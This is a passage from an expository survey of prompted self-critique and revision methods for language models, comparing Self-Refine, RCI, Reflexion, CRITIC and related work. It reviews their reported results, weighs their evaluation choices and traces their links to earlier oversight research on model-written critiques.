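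The critique has to be actionable (it proposes a concrete change) and specific (it points to particular phrases in the draft). The examples in the prompt show both. In one of the paper's cases, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply is that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains nothing about table tennis or how to play it, and misses what the user needs. The revision mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination and asks whether the user has played before.

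The critique can also include scores. For dialogue, the model rates a reply out of 3 on qualities such as how informative or specific it is. A high score can end the loop before all four rounds are complete, which works only if the model can recognise a good answer.

Scores matter most when a revision improves one quality and damages another. When inventing an acronym for a title, the model first proposed USTACCSF and scored it 11 out of 25. Its next three versions were TACC-SIM (17), TACCSF (12) and TACC-SIMF (17). For acronyms, Self-Refine returns the version with the highest score rather than the last one.

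### What the seven tasks measured

Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on seven tasks. These are the GPT-4 results in the May 2023 version of the paper:

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference of judges | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference of judges | 25.4 | 74.6 |
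| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference of judges | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | Words included | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The Self-Refine abstract reports an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but that average mixes quite different quantities. In the dialogue task, the two GPT-4 figures are shares of the same comparisons, so they add up to 100. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four, which is a clear win, but the 49-point "gain" is twice the distance from an even split. On code speed and maths, where a computer could check the result, the average gain across the three models was only 3.5 points, and for maths it was almost zero.

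The sentence-writing task, which had both an automatic score and large gains, suits the method unusually well because a model that has to use 30 words will probably miss some and can easily check which ones. In the published version of December 2023, Madaan and colleagues changed the scoring so that a sentence had to make sense, as judged by GPT-4, as well as include more of the words. GPT-4's own sentences then scored 4.4 without the loop and 61.3 with it, so the size of the gain depended heavily on how they measured it.

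The human evaluation of Self-Refine was blind and covered 150 examples for each of three tasks, but the researchers did the judging themselves. They preferred Self-Refine to the plain output by 75 to 21 per cent for sentiment, 45 to 12 for acronyms and 48 to 20 for dialogue, with ties making up the rest. They may have recognised their method's style even without labels, and no outside judges checked the results.

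The other judge was GPT-4, which agreed with the human verdicts between 68 and 82 per cent of the time. For acronyms, it was instructed to consider ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title and positive connotations, the same four qualities that the critique step in the loop scored. This gave the revised acronyms an advantage over the plain drafts, because the model had revised them to meet the judge's criteria.

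### How much the feedback contributed

To test whether the critique was doing any work, Madaan and colleagues compared their specific feedback with generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with repeated revision without feedback:

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
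| Reversing sentiment (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results in every comparison. On code, ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9. The full loop, which used specific feedback, raised that score by 3.6 points, generic feedback by more than half as much, and a bare request for revision by 0.9. On acronyms, too, most of the gain remained without specific feedback.

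The zero for sentiment is weaker evidence for critiques than it appears. In the published version, Madaan and colleagues write that without feedback the model had no clear instructions about how to change the review, and it either repeated its output or made unrelated changes. The comparison therefore shows that a model needs to be given the goal of a revision, which one sentence in the prompt could also have stated. Bai and colleagues' direct revision was a fairer test in this respect, because the revision request named the content to remove. In that test, the critique added little for large models.

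The researchers also tested whether writing several drafts without feedback would do as well. Judges compared the Self-Refine output with four ChatGPT drafts at once and still preferred Self-Refine. This is a demanding test, because even a perfect method of choosing among the four drafts would not have won. But it covered only the sentiment and acronym tasks, and the critique prompt contained guidance about quality that the drafting prompt lacked. For code, where a program can time each candidate, sampling did slightly better in the paper's appendix. Sampling 32 programs, with a prompt from the team's earlier work on code speed, optimised 38.3 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for GPT-4 with Self-Refine. The comparison is loose because the underlying models differed.

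When Self-Refine failed, the fault was mostly in the critique. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from the code and maths tasks, half of them successes and half failures. In 33 per cent of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 per cent it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6 per cent, about two of the 35 failures, came from carrying out good advice badly. In a third of the successes, the model improved its answer even though the feedback was partly wrong. The sample is small, but Olausson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4's code repairs a few months later.

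The problem is clearest in maths, where ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94 per cent of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. A chain of plausible steps can hide a single bad one, and a model that cannot find the error leaves the draft unchanged. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1 to 68.9 per cent, ChatGPT from 74.8 to 76.2 and GPT-4 from 92.9 to 93.8. These gains are modest, so the models usually failed to correct an answer even when they were told it was wrong.

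The published version adds a test in which instructions replace the worked examples. ChatGPT's maths score then rose from 22.1 to 59.0 per cent. Its first programs had left out the statement that returns the answer in 71 per cent of cases, and the loop usually put it back. When the first program was valid, the loop did not improve the score, so the rise need not contradict the other results.

The method also needed a strong model. Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, could write drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, Vicuna tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's maths answers, their score rose from 24.2 to 40.5 per cent. Saunders's and Scheurer's groups had found the same limit in small models in 2022.

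### The paper's account of its origins

Madaan and colleagues introduce Self-Refine by comparing it to human problem-solving. They cite Flower and Hayes, a 1962 paper by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and a 1983 work on creativity by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. They also give two examples of their own: a person who writes "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague and then thinks of a politer version, and a programmer who tidies up a quick first attempt. These sources and examples don't account for the details of the method. Simon had described problem-solving as trial and error guided by signs of progress, and Flower and Hayes's writers did not work in rounds. The human analogy explains why the loop seemed natural, but not why it was applied to language models when it was, since people had been redrafting for centuries.

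Self-Refine drew much more specifically on recent work on text, as shared authors and a borrowed experiment indicate. Madaan, Tandon, Clark and Yang combined user feedback with a trained corrector in 2021 and with prompts in 2022. Self-Refine then had the model write the feedback itself. Sean Welleck, joint first author of the paper on trained correctors, is also a co-author of Self-Refine, and its oracle experiment in maths follows an earlier one of his, as noted in the appendix.

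The appendix lists three advantages of Self-Refine over Welleck's method. Self-Refine generates explicit feedback, doesn't need a separate corrector for each task, and scored 55.7 per cent on the maths benchmark with GPT-3, against 45.9 for the trained corrector. The same appendix gives 52.0 per cent for GPT-3 with a better drafting prompt and no revision, so most of that lead probably came from better first drafts.

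The published Self-Refine paper sorts the most similar methods into two groups. *PEER*, CodeRL, Welleck's correctors and the OpenAI critique model are "learned refiners". Re3, Reflexion and a system that checks facts against outside sources are "prompted refiners", like Self-Refine. The appendix describes Re3 as roughly the same method restricted to one domain, with trained critics. By the team's own account, the closest prompted method and the closest trained method both came from research on text.

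The main comparison in *Self-Refine* omits *Constitutional AI*. The paper mentions it only in a list of works that use feedback and in an appendix table, which summarises it as a way of training on automatically produced critiques and revisions. That summary is accurate about the purpose but obscures the resemblance between the two methods, because *Constitutional AI* also used prompts with worked examples to generate the critiques and revisions.

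### The claim to be the only method

The published paper calls Self-Refine "the only method that generates feedback using an LLM on its own output" to refine that output with the same model. As worded, this is wrong, because Saunders and colleagues had already used a single model to write, criticise and revise a summary, and Bai and colleagues had done the same for harmful answers with a model that had no training in criticism. Madaan's team cited both papers.

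A more defensible claim is that nobody before March 2023 had shown that the prompted loop helped on as wide a range of tasks as Self-Refine covered. OpenAI's critic needed training, and Anthropic's revised answers never reached users. Self-Refine gave the revised answer to the user, worked with models that anyone could pay to use, and covered code, dialogue and wordplay, not just a single kind of fault. Even then Self-Refine was not alone, because RCI appeared in the same month. The published version of Self-Refine cites RCI only as a method for acting in simulated environments, and not for its critiques.

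The first version of the paper, from March 2023, already began by comparing the method to how people revise their writing and reported an average gain of 20 points on seven tasks. Its abstract contrasted the method with unnamed "earlier work" that needed training data or reinforcement learning, and presented feedback on several aspects at once as part of the main idea. The May version dropped both points from the abstract and put more weight on the finding that even GPT-4 could improve without further training, but it kept the same account of where the idea came from.

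If oversight research did contribute something to Self-Refine, it was most likely the step of replacing the user with the model. The feedback-memory papers relied on people to spot mistakes, and the papers from OpenAI and Anthropic had since shown that a model could do this for its own answers. Madaan's team knew of both by the time of the published version. Welleck had cited the OpenAI paper by the autumn of 2022, several months before Self-Refine, as an example of editing with models trained on human critiques, so at least one co-author knew of the critique research early enough for it to have influenced the work.

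But the group also had closer sources. Welleck's team had already prompted GPT-3 to write feedback on another model's arithmetic, and Re3 had used GPT-3 to find and correct contradictions in its own stories. The acknowledgements thank Graham Neubig, who had co-written a 2022 paper on modelling how people edit text, and several researchers at Google, but nobody from the OpenAI, Anthropic or New York groups. The critique research may have encouraged the last step, but the team probably did not need it, having already spent more than a year working on corrections in ordinary language.

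## Chain-of-thought prompting, agents and tools: RCI, Reflexion and CRITIC

In a prompted loop, the model reads a critique it has just written, so the loop can help only if the model's own text changes what it writes next. Researchers at Google showed that it does, using chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic, some months before Saunders and colleagues tried prompting a model for critiques. The technique soon spread to agents, programs in which a language model picks an action, sees the result and picks again. RCI, Reflexion and CRITIC all build on this work.

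### Writing out the steps before the answer

An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each example question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps between them, and the model then wrote out its own steps for new questions. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples with only answers, the model answers 27. After examples with steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including its own, so the intermediate result becomes part of the input to the next step.

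With eight such examples in the prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems that Self-Refine and many other methods later used. Only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they gave no working. Small models likewise gained nothing from criticising themselves.

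Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the reasoning helps. The score stayed at the baseline when the model wrote a row of dots of similar length instead, and when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. So the content of the text matters, and it has to come before the answer that depends on it. A critique comes before the revision, so it can help if its content is good.

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers. In 46 per cent, the reasoning was right apart from a small slip, such as a calculator error or a missing step, and the rest contained major errors. Revision might fix the first kind. Written reasoning also gives a critic something to inspect, and they list the chance to find where the reasoning went wrong as an advantage of their method, although they did not have a model do this.

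Shortly before chain-of-thought prompting got its name, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Nye and one of those colleagues, Jacob Austin, had also worked on the 2021 study of code generation that both Saunders's team and Xia and Zhang cite as a source on revision. So some of the people who first had language models write down their working were also among the first to have them revise code from people's comments.

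*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), from an overlapping team, samples many chains for one question and returns the answer that most of them reach. It needs no training and beat a single chain on every task tested. The chains are not criticized and have no access to one another. The method is mainly an alternative use of the computation that a critique-and-revise loop would need, though some loops include it. Self-Debugging, for example, starts from a majority vote when it has several drafts. Denny Zhou, the last author of the Self-Debugging paper, co-wrote both the chain-of-thought and self-consistency papers, which strengthens the case that Self-Debugging took its explanation step from this research.

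### ReAct

In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It writes a thought, then an action such as a search, and a program adds the result to the prompt as an observation that the next thought can take into account.

The Reflexion paper by Shinn and colleagues includes a run that shows both the method and its weakness. The model has to name the role that the actor who starred in *Grown-Ups* was best known for in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It searches for *Grown-Ups* and gets a cast list that includes Sam Kelly. It then searches for the sitcom, finds no exact match, picks Gorden Kaye from a list of similar titles, and answers with Kaye's role, René Artois. But Kaye is not in the film's cast list, which was still in the prompt, and nothing in the procedure made the model check its answer against that list.

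ReAct has a draft and outside information but no critique of a finished answer, though Yao's team briefly tried having a person redirect the model's reasoning after a mistake. Shinn and colleagues cite this experiment and present Reflexion as a way to do this without a person.

### RCI

Kim and colleagues developed RCI as part of a project to have a language model operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. After the model writes a draft, they give it two fixed instructions, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" and then "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". Unlike Self-Refine's worked examples or the principles in Constitutional AI, these instructions do not describe what kind of fault to look for.

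They illustrate it with a maths problem. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The question is how much they have in total. In its draft, the model calculates that the mother earns $30,000 and gives that as the total. In its critique, it notes that the total should include all three people, and it revises the answer to $45,000. When asked to think step by step, without a critique, the model gave the same wrong total of $30,000.

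Kim and colleagues ran RCI on eight sets of reasoning problems with GPT-3.5, allowing two rounds. The main results come from the oracle setting, in which the loop stops at a right answer. An appendix gives the results without that signal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight sets:

| Problems | Single answer | RCI, stopping when right | RCI without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
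| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.0 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| SingleEq (simpler maths) | 86.6 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.2 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.6 | 68.1 | 46.1 |

Without the signal, RCI scored below a single answer on seven of the eight sets. The score fell most on CommonsenseQA, where the instruction to find problems evidently led the model to abandon many correct answers. An older technique that takes less computation did better on GSM8K. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues had found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question gets a model to write out its reasoning without any examples. In Kim and colleagues' tests, that sentence raised the GSM8K score to 82.3, and adding RCI without the signal lowered it to 74.4.

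The results on computer tasks are more favourable. They come from MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages, each with an instruction such as ticking certain boxes or forwarding an email. The model reads the page's code and issues one command at a time, in three steps:

1. The model writes a plan, criticises it and rewrites it.
2. It turns the next item of the plan into a command for this particular page. "Click the email from Bob", for instance, has to become a click on a specific element.
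3. A program checks whether the command has a valid format. If not, the model rewrites it, up to three times.

Only the first step has a written critique. The second is direct revision, and the third relies on external feedback from the format check. Kim and colleagues call the last two steps "implicit RCI". The second step can fix errors or introduce them. When the model had to send the reply "Vel id at." and left off the full stop, this step put it back. In another task, the model correctly chose the button marked "x" in a dialogue box, but this step changed the choice to "OK", and the researchers dropped the step for that task.

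The agent's prompt included two or three demonstrations per task. It scored 37 percentage points above the best results from supervised learning and 27 above the best from reinforcement learning, and roughly matched systems that combined the two, one of which had learned from 2.4 million human demonstrations. All three steps contributed about equally overall, but on the simpler tasks, leaving out the format step cut success by 60 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from making commands valid, which has little to do with self-criticism.

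*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) reran RCI with different numbers of rounds on four of the tasks. One written critique raised the agent's success at ticking the right checkboxes from 87–94 per cent to 94–100 per cent. It lowered success at pressing a named button from 100 per cent to 84–92 per cent, and at clicking a link from 95–99 per cent to 88–91 per cent. On the fourth task the agent succeeded every time, with or without the critique. The paper still recommends one critique, but notes that the best setting differs between tasks.

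Of the prompted methods of 2023, RCI has the clearest link to oversight research, because the RCI paper says it builds on the finding that models can detect their own errors. Its appendix adds that Saunders and colleagues "used a similar approach to ours" to speed up human evaluation. However, the paper presents RCI as a reasoning technique and names ReAct as closely related work. It also claims to be the first to show that an instruction as general as "find problems with this plan" improves reasoning. That claim is narrower than Self-Refine's and easier to defend, although the paper's own results without the signal weaken it.

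It is much less certain that RCI depended on oversight research. Kim and colleagues queried OpenAI's models between January and March 2023, so they had probably begun before Reflexion or Self-Refine came out. They needed a way to repair faulty commands on web pages whether or not a model could criticise itself, and researchers on planning already had one. In 2022 Shreyas Sundara Raman and colleagues had described "corrective re-prompting", in which a program checks whether the conditions for an action hold and asks the model again if they do not. The RCI paper cites this work too. In discussing wider impacts, Kim and colleagues warn of catastrophic runaway events and suggest that researchers discuss how to slow AI development if necessary. Given this concern about AI risk, it is unsurprising that they had come across oversight research.

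### Reflexion

Self-Refine and RCI rewrite a draft. Reflexion makes the agent start the task again with notes on what went wrong. The conference version of the paper divides the system into three parts. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes the notes. In the notation used earlier, with *a* for a whole attempt, *v* for the verdict, *E* for the evaluator and *m* for the stored notes, a round looks like this:

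- attempt: *a*ₜ = *M*(*p*_act ‖ *x* ‖ *m*)
- verdict: *v*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ)
- reflection: *r*ₜ = *M*(*p*_reflect ‖ *x* ‖ *a*ₜ ‖ *v*ₜ ‖ *m*)
- memory: *m* = the latest reflections, between one and three of them

The limit on *m* keeps the prompt within the length the model can process. The evaluator varies with the task. For household tasks, it is the simulator plus a rule that flags an attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action to no effect or takes more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia, it compares the answer with the correct one. For programming, it is a set of unit tests that the model writes itself.

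AlfWorld is a text-only household simulator. In one task the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt it picks up the mug from desk 1, which also has a lamp, but then looks for a lamp elsewhere. It wrongly concludes that there is one on desk 2 and twice tries to switch it on. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. Without reflections, the agent needed six attempts.

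The reflection's diagnosis was wrong, since the order did not matter and the agent took the mug first again. The location of the lamp helped instead. The *'Allo 'Allo!* question is similar. The reflection printed with it recommends searching for Kaye, the source of the wrong answer, but the second attempt searched for Sam Kelly and correctly answered Captain Hans Geering. Bai and colleagues also found that revisions could improve after mistaken critiques. In AlfWorld, a mistaken reflection can also help because each attempt begins with the same arrangement of objects, so a remembered location is as useful as a lesson. The reflection would be less useful in a home where people moved the lamp.

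### What the notes and the tests each contributed

With Reflexion, the agent solved 130 of the 134 household tasks within 12 attempts. ReAct solved 63 per cent on the first attempt and 75 per cent when it could retry without reflections, so the reflections account for about 22 of the 34 points gained. On 100 Wikipedia questions, plain retries solved nothing new, while the agent with reflections went from 32 right answers to 54. As in RCI's main results, the correct answers determined when the agent tried again. On WebShop, a simulated online store, reflections raised success only from 33 to 35 per cent, against 34 for plain retries, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts. They attributed this to the store's search engine, whose results the agent couldn't improve by planning better.

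The programming experiments, which used GPT-4, were a stricter test of the method because the agent could not see the hidden tests that decided its score. It wrote its own tests, revised its program until it passed them, and submitted it once. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, it solved 91.0 per cent of problems, compared with 80.1 for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used, it solved 77.1 per cent, below GPT-4's 80.1. Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower score to bad tests, which led the agent to stop revising and submit a faulty program. Programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong 16.3 per cent of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval.

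They also took the method apart on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, another programming language:

| Agent writes tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Neither tests nor reflections helped alone. Without tests, the agent had no way to detect that a program was finished, so it kept editing and broke correct code. With tests but no reflections, it could detect that something was wrong but did no better. With 50 problems, each 8-point gap is four problems, so the exact sizes mean little. But the drop from 60 to 52 is consistent with what happened to RCI without the answer signal.

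### Where Reflexion came from

The first version of Reflexion, from March 2023, had a different subtitle, "an autonomous agent with dynamic memory and self-reflection". The conference version calls the method "verbal reinforcement learning", meaning that the agent learns from rewards by changing the notes in its prompt rather than its weights. The first version already describes the agent in reinforcement learning terms, with states, actions and a reward of 0 or 1. It had no programming experiments and used only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

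Reflexion explains its idea by comparing it to how people learn from mistakes through trial and error. It adopted ReAct directly, using it as the actor in all its experiments, and the link grew closer when Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, two of ReAct's creators, joined as co-authors of the conference version. Reflexion might not have taken the form it did without ReAct, since the notes it has the model write are reflections on a written record of thoughts and actions. But Shinn and colleagues say their method can extend any way of making decisions, so the idea depends less on ReAct than the experiments do.

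The first version names two other predecessors from research on agents. *Inner Monologue* (2022) gave a model written feedback on whether each action had succeeded, and *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) had a model explain why it failed at one part of a long task and then plan again. Research on agents therefore already used written criticism of failed steps, and Reflexion extended it to mistakes that become clear only at the end of an attempt.

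The first version of Reflexion, like the conference version, cites neither the OpenAI critique paper nor *Constitutional AI*. It cites two other papers by OpenAI researchers concerned with alignment, on WebGPT and InstructGPT, but only as examples of capable models. The critique research came first, but there is therefore no evidence that the Reflexion researchers knew of it. Indirect influence through Self-Refine and the RCI paper cannot explain where Reflexion came from either, because its first version appeared about ten days before those papers and cites neither. Of the 2023 methods, Reflexion has the strongest case for having been invented independently of oversight research.

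### Checking text against evidence

A reflection or a self-written critique relies on information the model already has, which is a poor basis for checking facts. In October 2022, two months before *Constitutional AI*, Luyu Gao and colleagues released RARR, which uses search results to revise text. A prompted model reads a passage and writes questions about its claims. A search engine finds relevant pages, and the model checks whether each one contradicts the passage. Any contradiction serves as the critique, and the model edits the passage to fix it while preserving as much of the original as it can. Gao also co-authored Self-Refine, so Madaan's team included someone who had already built a prompted system for finding faults and revising.

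In February 2023 Baolin Peng and colleagues at Microsoft published *Check Your Facts and Try Again*. Their system gathers evidence, has ChatGPT write an answer, and checks the answer against the evidence. If the answer fails, the system describes the fault to ChatGPT and asks for another attempt. The system uses reinforcement learning to choose its next step, so it is not purely a prompted method, although ChatGPT's weights do not change.

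Three months later, CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, extended the same principle beyond factual text, with a different tool for each kind of task. In the question-answering version, the model first writes an answer by chain of thought. Given a second prompt, it judges whether the answer is plausible and true, writing search queries, reading short extracts from Google's top result and commenting on them as it goes. It then writes a corrected answer. For maths, the draft is a Python program and the tool is an interpreter, which returns the result or an error message. For offensive text, the tool is Perspective, a Google service that scores writing for toxicity.

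To measure what the tools added, they also ran the loop with the tool removed, so that the model had to supply the evidence itself. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for ChatGPT. The first three rows are sets of 500 questions, and AmbigNQ, the first, consists of questions with several acceptable answers. "Wrong drafts only" is an oracle setting:

| Task | Before the loop | Loop without tools | Loop with tools | With tools, wrong drafts only |
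|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotPotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |

Searching accounted for two thirds of the gain on AmbigNQ and almost all of it on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. ReAct, using the same search tool, reached 52.0 on AmbigNQ and 39.1 on HotPotQA, so checking a finished answer worked much better than searching along the way on AmbigNQ but barely better on HotPotQA.

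The maths result fits less well with Gou and colleagues' conclusion that external feedback is crucial. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. With an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the loop lowered the score from 70.1 to 68.3 without the interpreter and raised it to 71.2 with the interpreter, so whether self-criticism alone helped in maths depended on the model.

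On GSM8K, Gou and colleagues also found that 363 of 1,319 first programs gave wrong answers. The loop corrected 117 of these but broke 41 of the 956 programs that had been right, for a net gain of 76. The interpreter helped most when its output was clearly unreasonable, such as a negative number where none was possible. The loop corrected 57 per cent of those errors but only 27 per cent of ordinary reasoning mistakes, which produce a plausible number and no warning.

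For offensive text, the chance that at least one of ChatGPT's 25 continuations was toxic fell from 19.2 to 4.0 per cent when it revised with Perspective, but rose to 22.3 per cent when it revised without it. Perspective also scored the final results, so the experiment can't show whether readers would find the text less offensive. Self-Refine's acronym test had the same flaw, though there a model did the judging.

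A later version of the paper adds Meta's open Llama 2 models and compares CRITIC with self-consistency, which takes a vote among several attempts. With the largest model, CRITIC scored higher on AmbigNQ, 63.0 to 51.5, and matched self-consistency on HotPotQA. With the 13-billion-parameter model, self-consistency scored higher on TriviaQA, 64.7 to 57.5. Voting can beat looking up answers when a model can already answer many of the questions without help.

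### What CRITIC credits

Gou and colleagues say they were inspired by how people use tools to check a first draft, by research on critical thinking and human cognition, and by fact-checking in journalism. They also adopted techniques from earlier prompting work. They credit chain-of-thought prompting for the first answers and the style of the prompts. As in ReAct, the prompts contain worked examples that mix reasoning with tool use, and the team reimplemented ReAct with their own search tool as a baseline. They clearly knew of RARR and of the system by Peng and colleagues, with whom they shared an employer, but the paper mainly uses both in a comparison table to show how CRITIC differs. CRITIC's question-answering loop resembles RARR closely enough to suggest adoption there too, though the paper doesn't acknowledge it.

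Gou and colleagues cite the OpenAI critique paper, by Saunders and colleagues, in several places. They list it as a trained method that depends on human feedback, and cite it again when they compare CRITIC with the best of several fresh answers. They also borrow its idea of a gap between what a model can generate, what it can recognise as wrong and what it can criticise, and apply that idea to factual questions. When asked whether its own answers to HotPotQA were true, ChatGPT was right 54 per cent of the time, or 76.5 per cent when it could consult a search engine. CRITIC therefore took a way of analysing and testing its loop from oversight research, but nothing in the paper indicates that the loop itself came from there.

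In an appendix to the later version, Gou and colleagues write that research on self-correction without tools "started at Self-Critique", meaning the OpenAI paper, and Constitutional AI, and extended to Reflexion, Self-Refine and Self-Debugging. This is the most direct statement of descent in any of these papers, but it is weak evidence. Gou and colleagues were classifying other people's work, and they wrote the appendix after October 2023, since it discusses papers from that month. Their order of publication is correct, but Reflexion's reference lists don't fit their account of influence.

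Gou and colleagues collected their results from OpenAI's models between January and April 2023, so they and Kim and colleagues were probably both working on their loops by January. The two loops were published about seven weeks apart.

### Reflection as something to train

Later work trains models to reflect instead of prompting them to. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, argue that methods like Reflexion have a basic weakness, because the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such a model rarely contradicts it. CRITIC has this problem too, since it treats the tool's output as evidence.

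Dong and colleagues list several successors. ExpeL (2024) keeps lessons from one task for use in others, but still leaves the weights alone. Agent-R (2025), ReflectRL and LoongReflect (both 2026) train a model on runs that went wrong and then recovered. Their own method has four steps:

1. They log 177,700 replies from tools, of which 24,510 are errors, sort the errors into eight types, and insert them into simulated environments based on 557 widely used tool services.
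2. Nine different models attempt the same tasks. An analysing model compares successful and failed runs and writes rules for recovering, 1,170 in all.
3. At the point where a run went wrong, they add the matching rule to the prompt and let the model continue. They keep the continuations that a program confirms as successful, delete the rule, and fine-tune on the result. The model learns to recover without the hint.
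4. They continue with reinforcement learning in environments where tools sometimes fail.

Starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, this method averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than earlier methods based on reflection. The rules serve the same purpose as Reflexion's notes, but each rule comes from comparing a failure with a success, often by different models, so the critic is no longer the model that failed. A rule also applies to every task in its environment, whereas a Reflexion note lasts only until the agent solves the task or gives up. Dong and colleagues begin their main review of earlier work on reflection with Reflexion and Self-Refine.

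## Is finding an error easier than avoiding it?

The oversight researchers and the people who built the prompted loops both assumed that a model can spot a fault in an answer more easily than it can write an answer without one. Kamoi and colleagues put this as "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them" and trace it to the OpenAI critique paper. If the assumption fails for some task, the model's critique of its draft adds nothing useful, and revising is at best a second attempt at the answer.

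The usual argument that finding an error is easier than avoiding it comes from the theory of computation, where many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring a set of points, using only a few colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a quick way to do this for every large graph, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each line. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the argument carries over to language models. The theory counts the steps a program needs, but a language model does not run the checking program. If it mostly recalls patterns from its training data, which they call approximate retrieval, checking may not be easy for it, even when the procedure is short.

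### Helping a person and helping the model

The assumption that finding an error is easier than avoiding it supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a critique helps a person judge an answer. The second is that a critique helps the model that wrote the answer improve it, which requires much more to go right.

Suppose a model colours a graph correctly, then writes a critique claiming that points 2 and 5 are both red and share a line. A person can check the list of lines, find none between 2 and 5, and ignore the critique. If the colouring had been wrong, a critique with one true objection and three false ones would still have helped the person, because one true objection is enough to show that the answer is wrong. In self-refinement, no person checks the critique. If the model accepts its own false objection, it recolours point 5 and may spoil a correct answer.

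A little arithmetic shows how demanding the second claim is. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *f* the share of wrong drafts that the loop fixes, and *b* the share of right drafts that it breaks. Accuracy after the loop is

*a* + (1 − *a*)·*f* − *a*·*b*

The loop therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)·*f* is larger than *a*·*b*. A model that starts at 95 per cent accuracy has to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. In an oracle setting *b* is zero, so the loop cannot lower accuracy.

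The planted-flaw experiment by Saunders and colleagues is good evidence for the first claim. Most of the research since 2023 has tested the second.

### Self-correction on reasoning problems

The best-known test is by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Two of the team, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, had published Self-Debugging six months earlier. They reran the RCI and Reflexion procedures for up to two rounds, first with the correct answers deciding when to stop and then without them. The table gives percentages of correct answers on school maths (GSM8K) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA):

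| Model and problems | Single answer | One round | Two rounds | Two rounds, stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column reproduces the gains that the original papers reported, but those gains disappear in the two columns before it. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet tried would have reached about 88 per cent in the same two rounds, close to the 89.7 for GPT-3.5.

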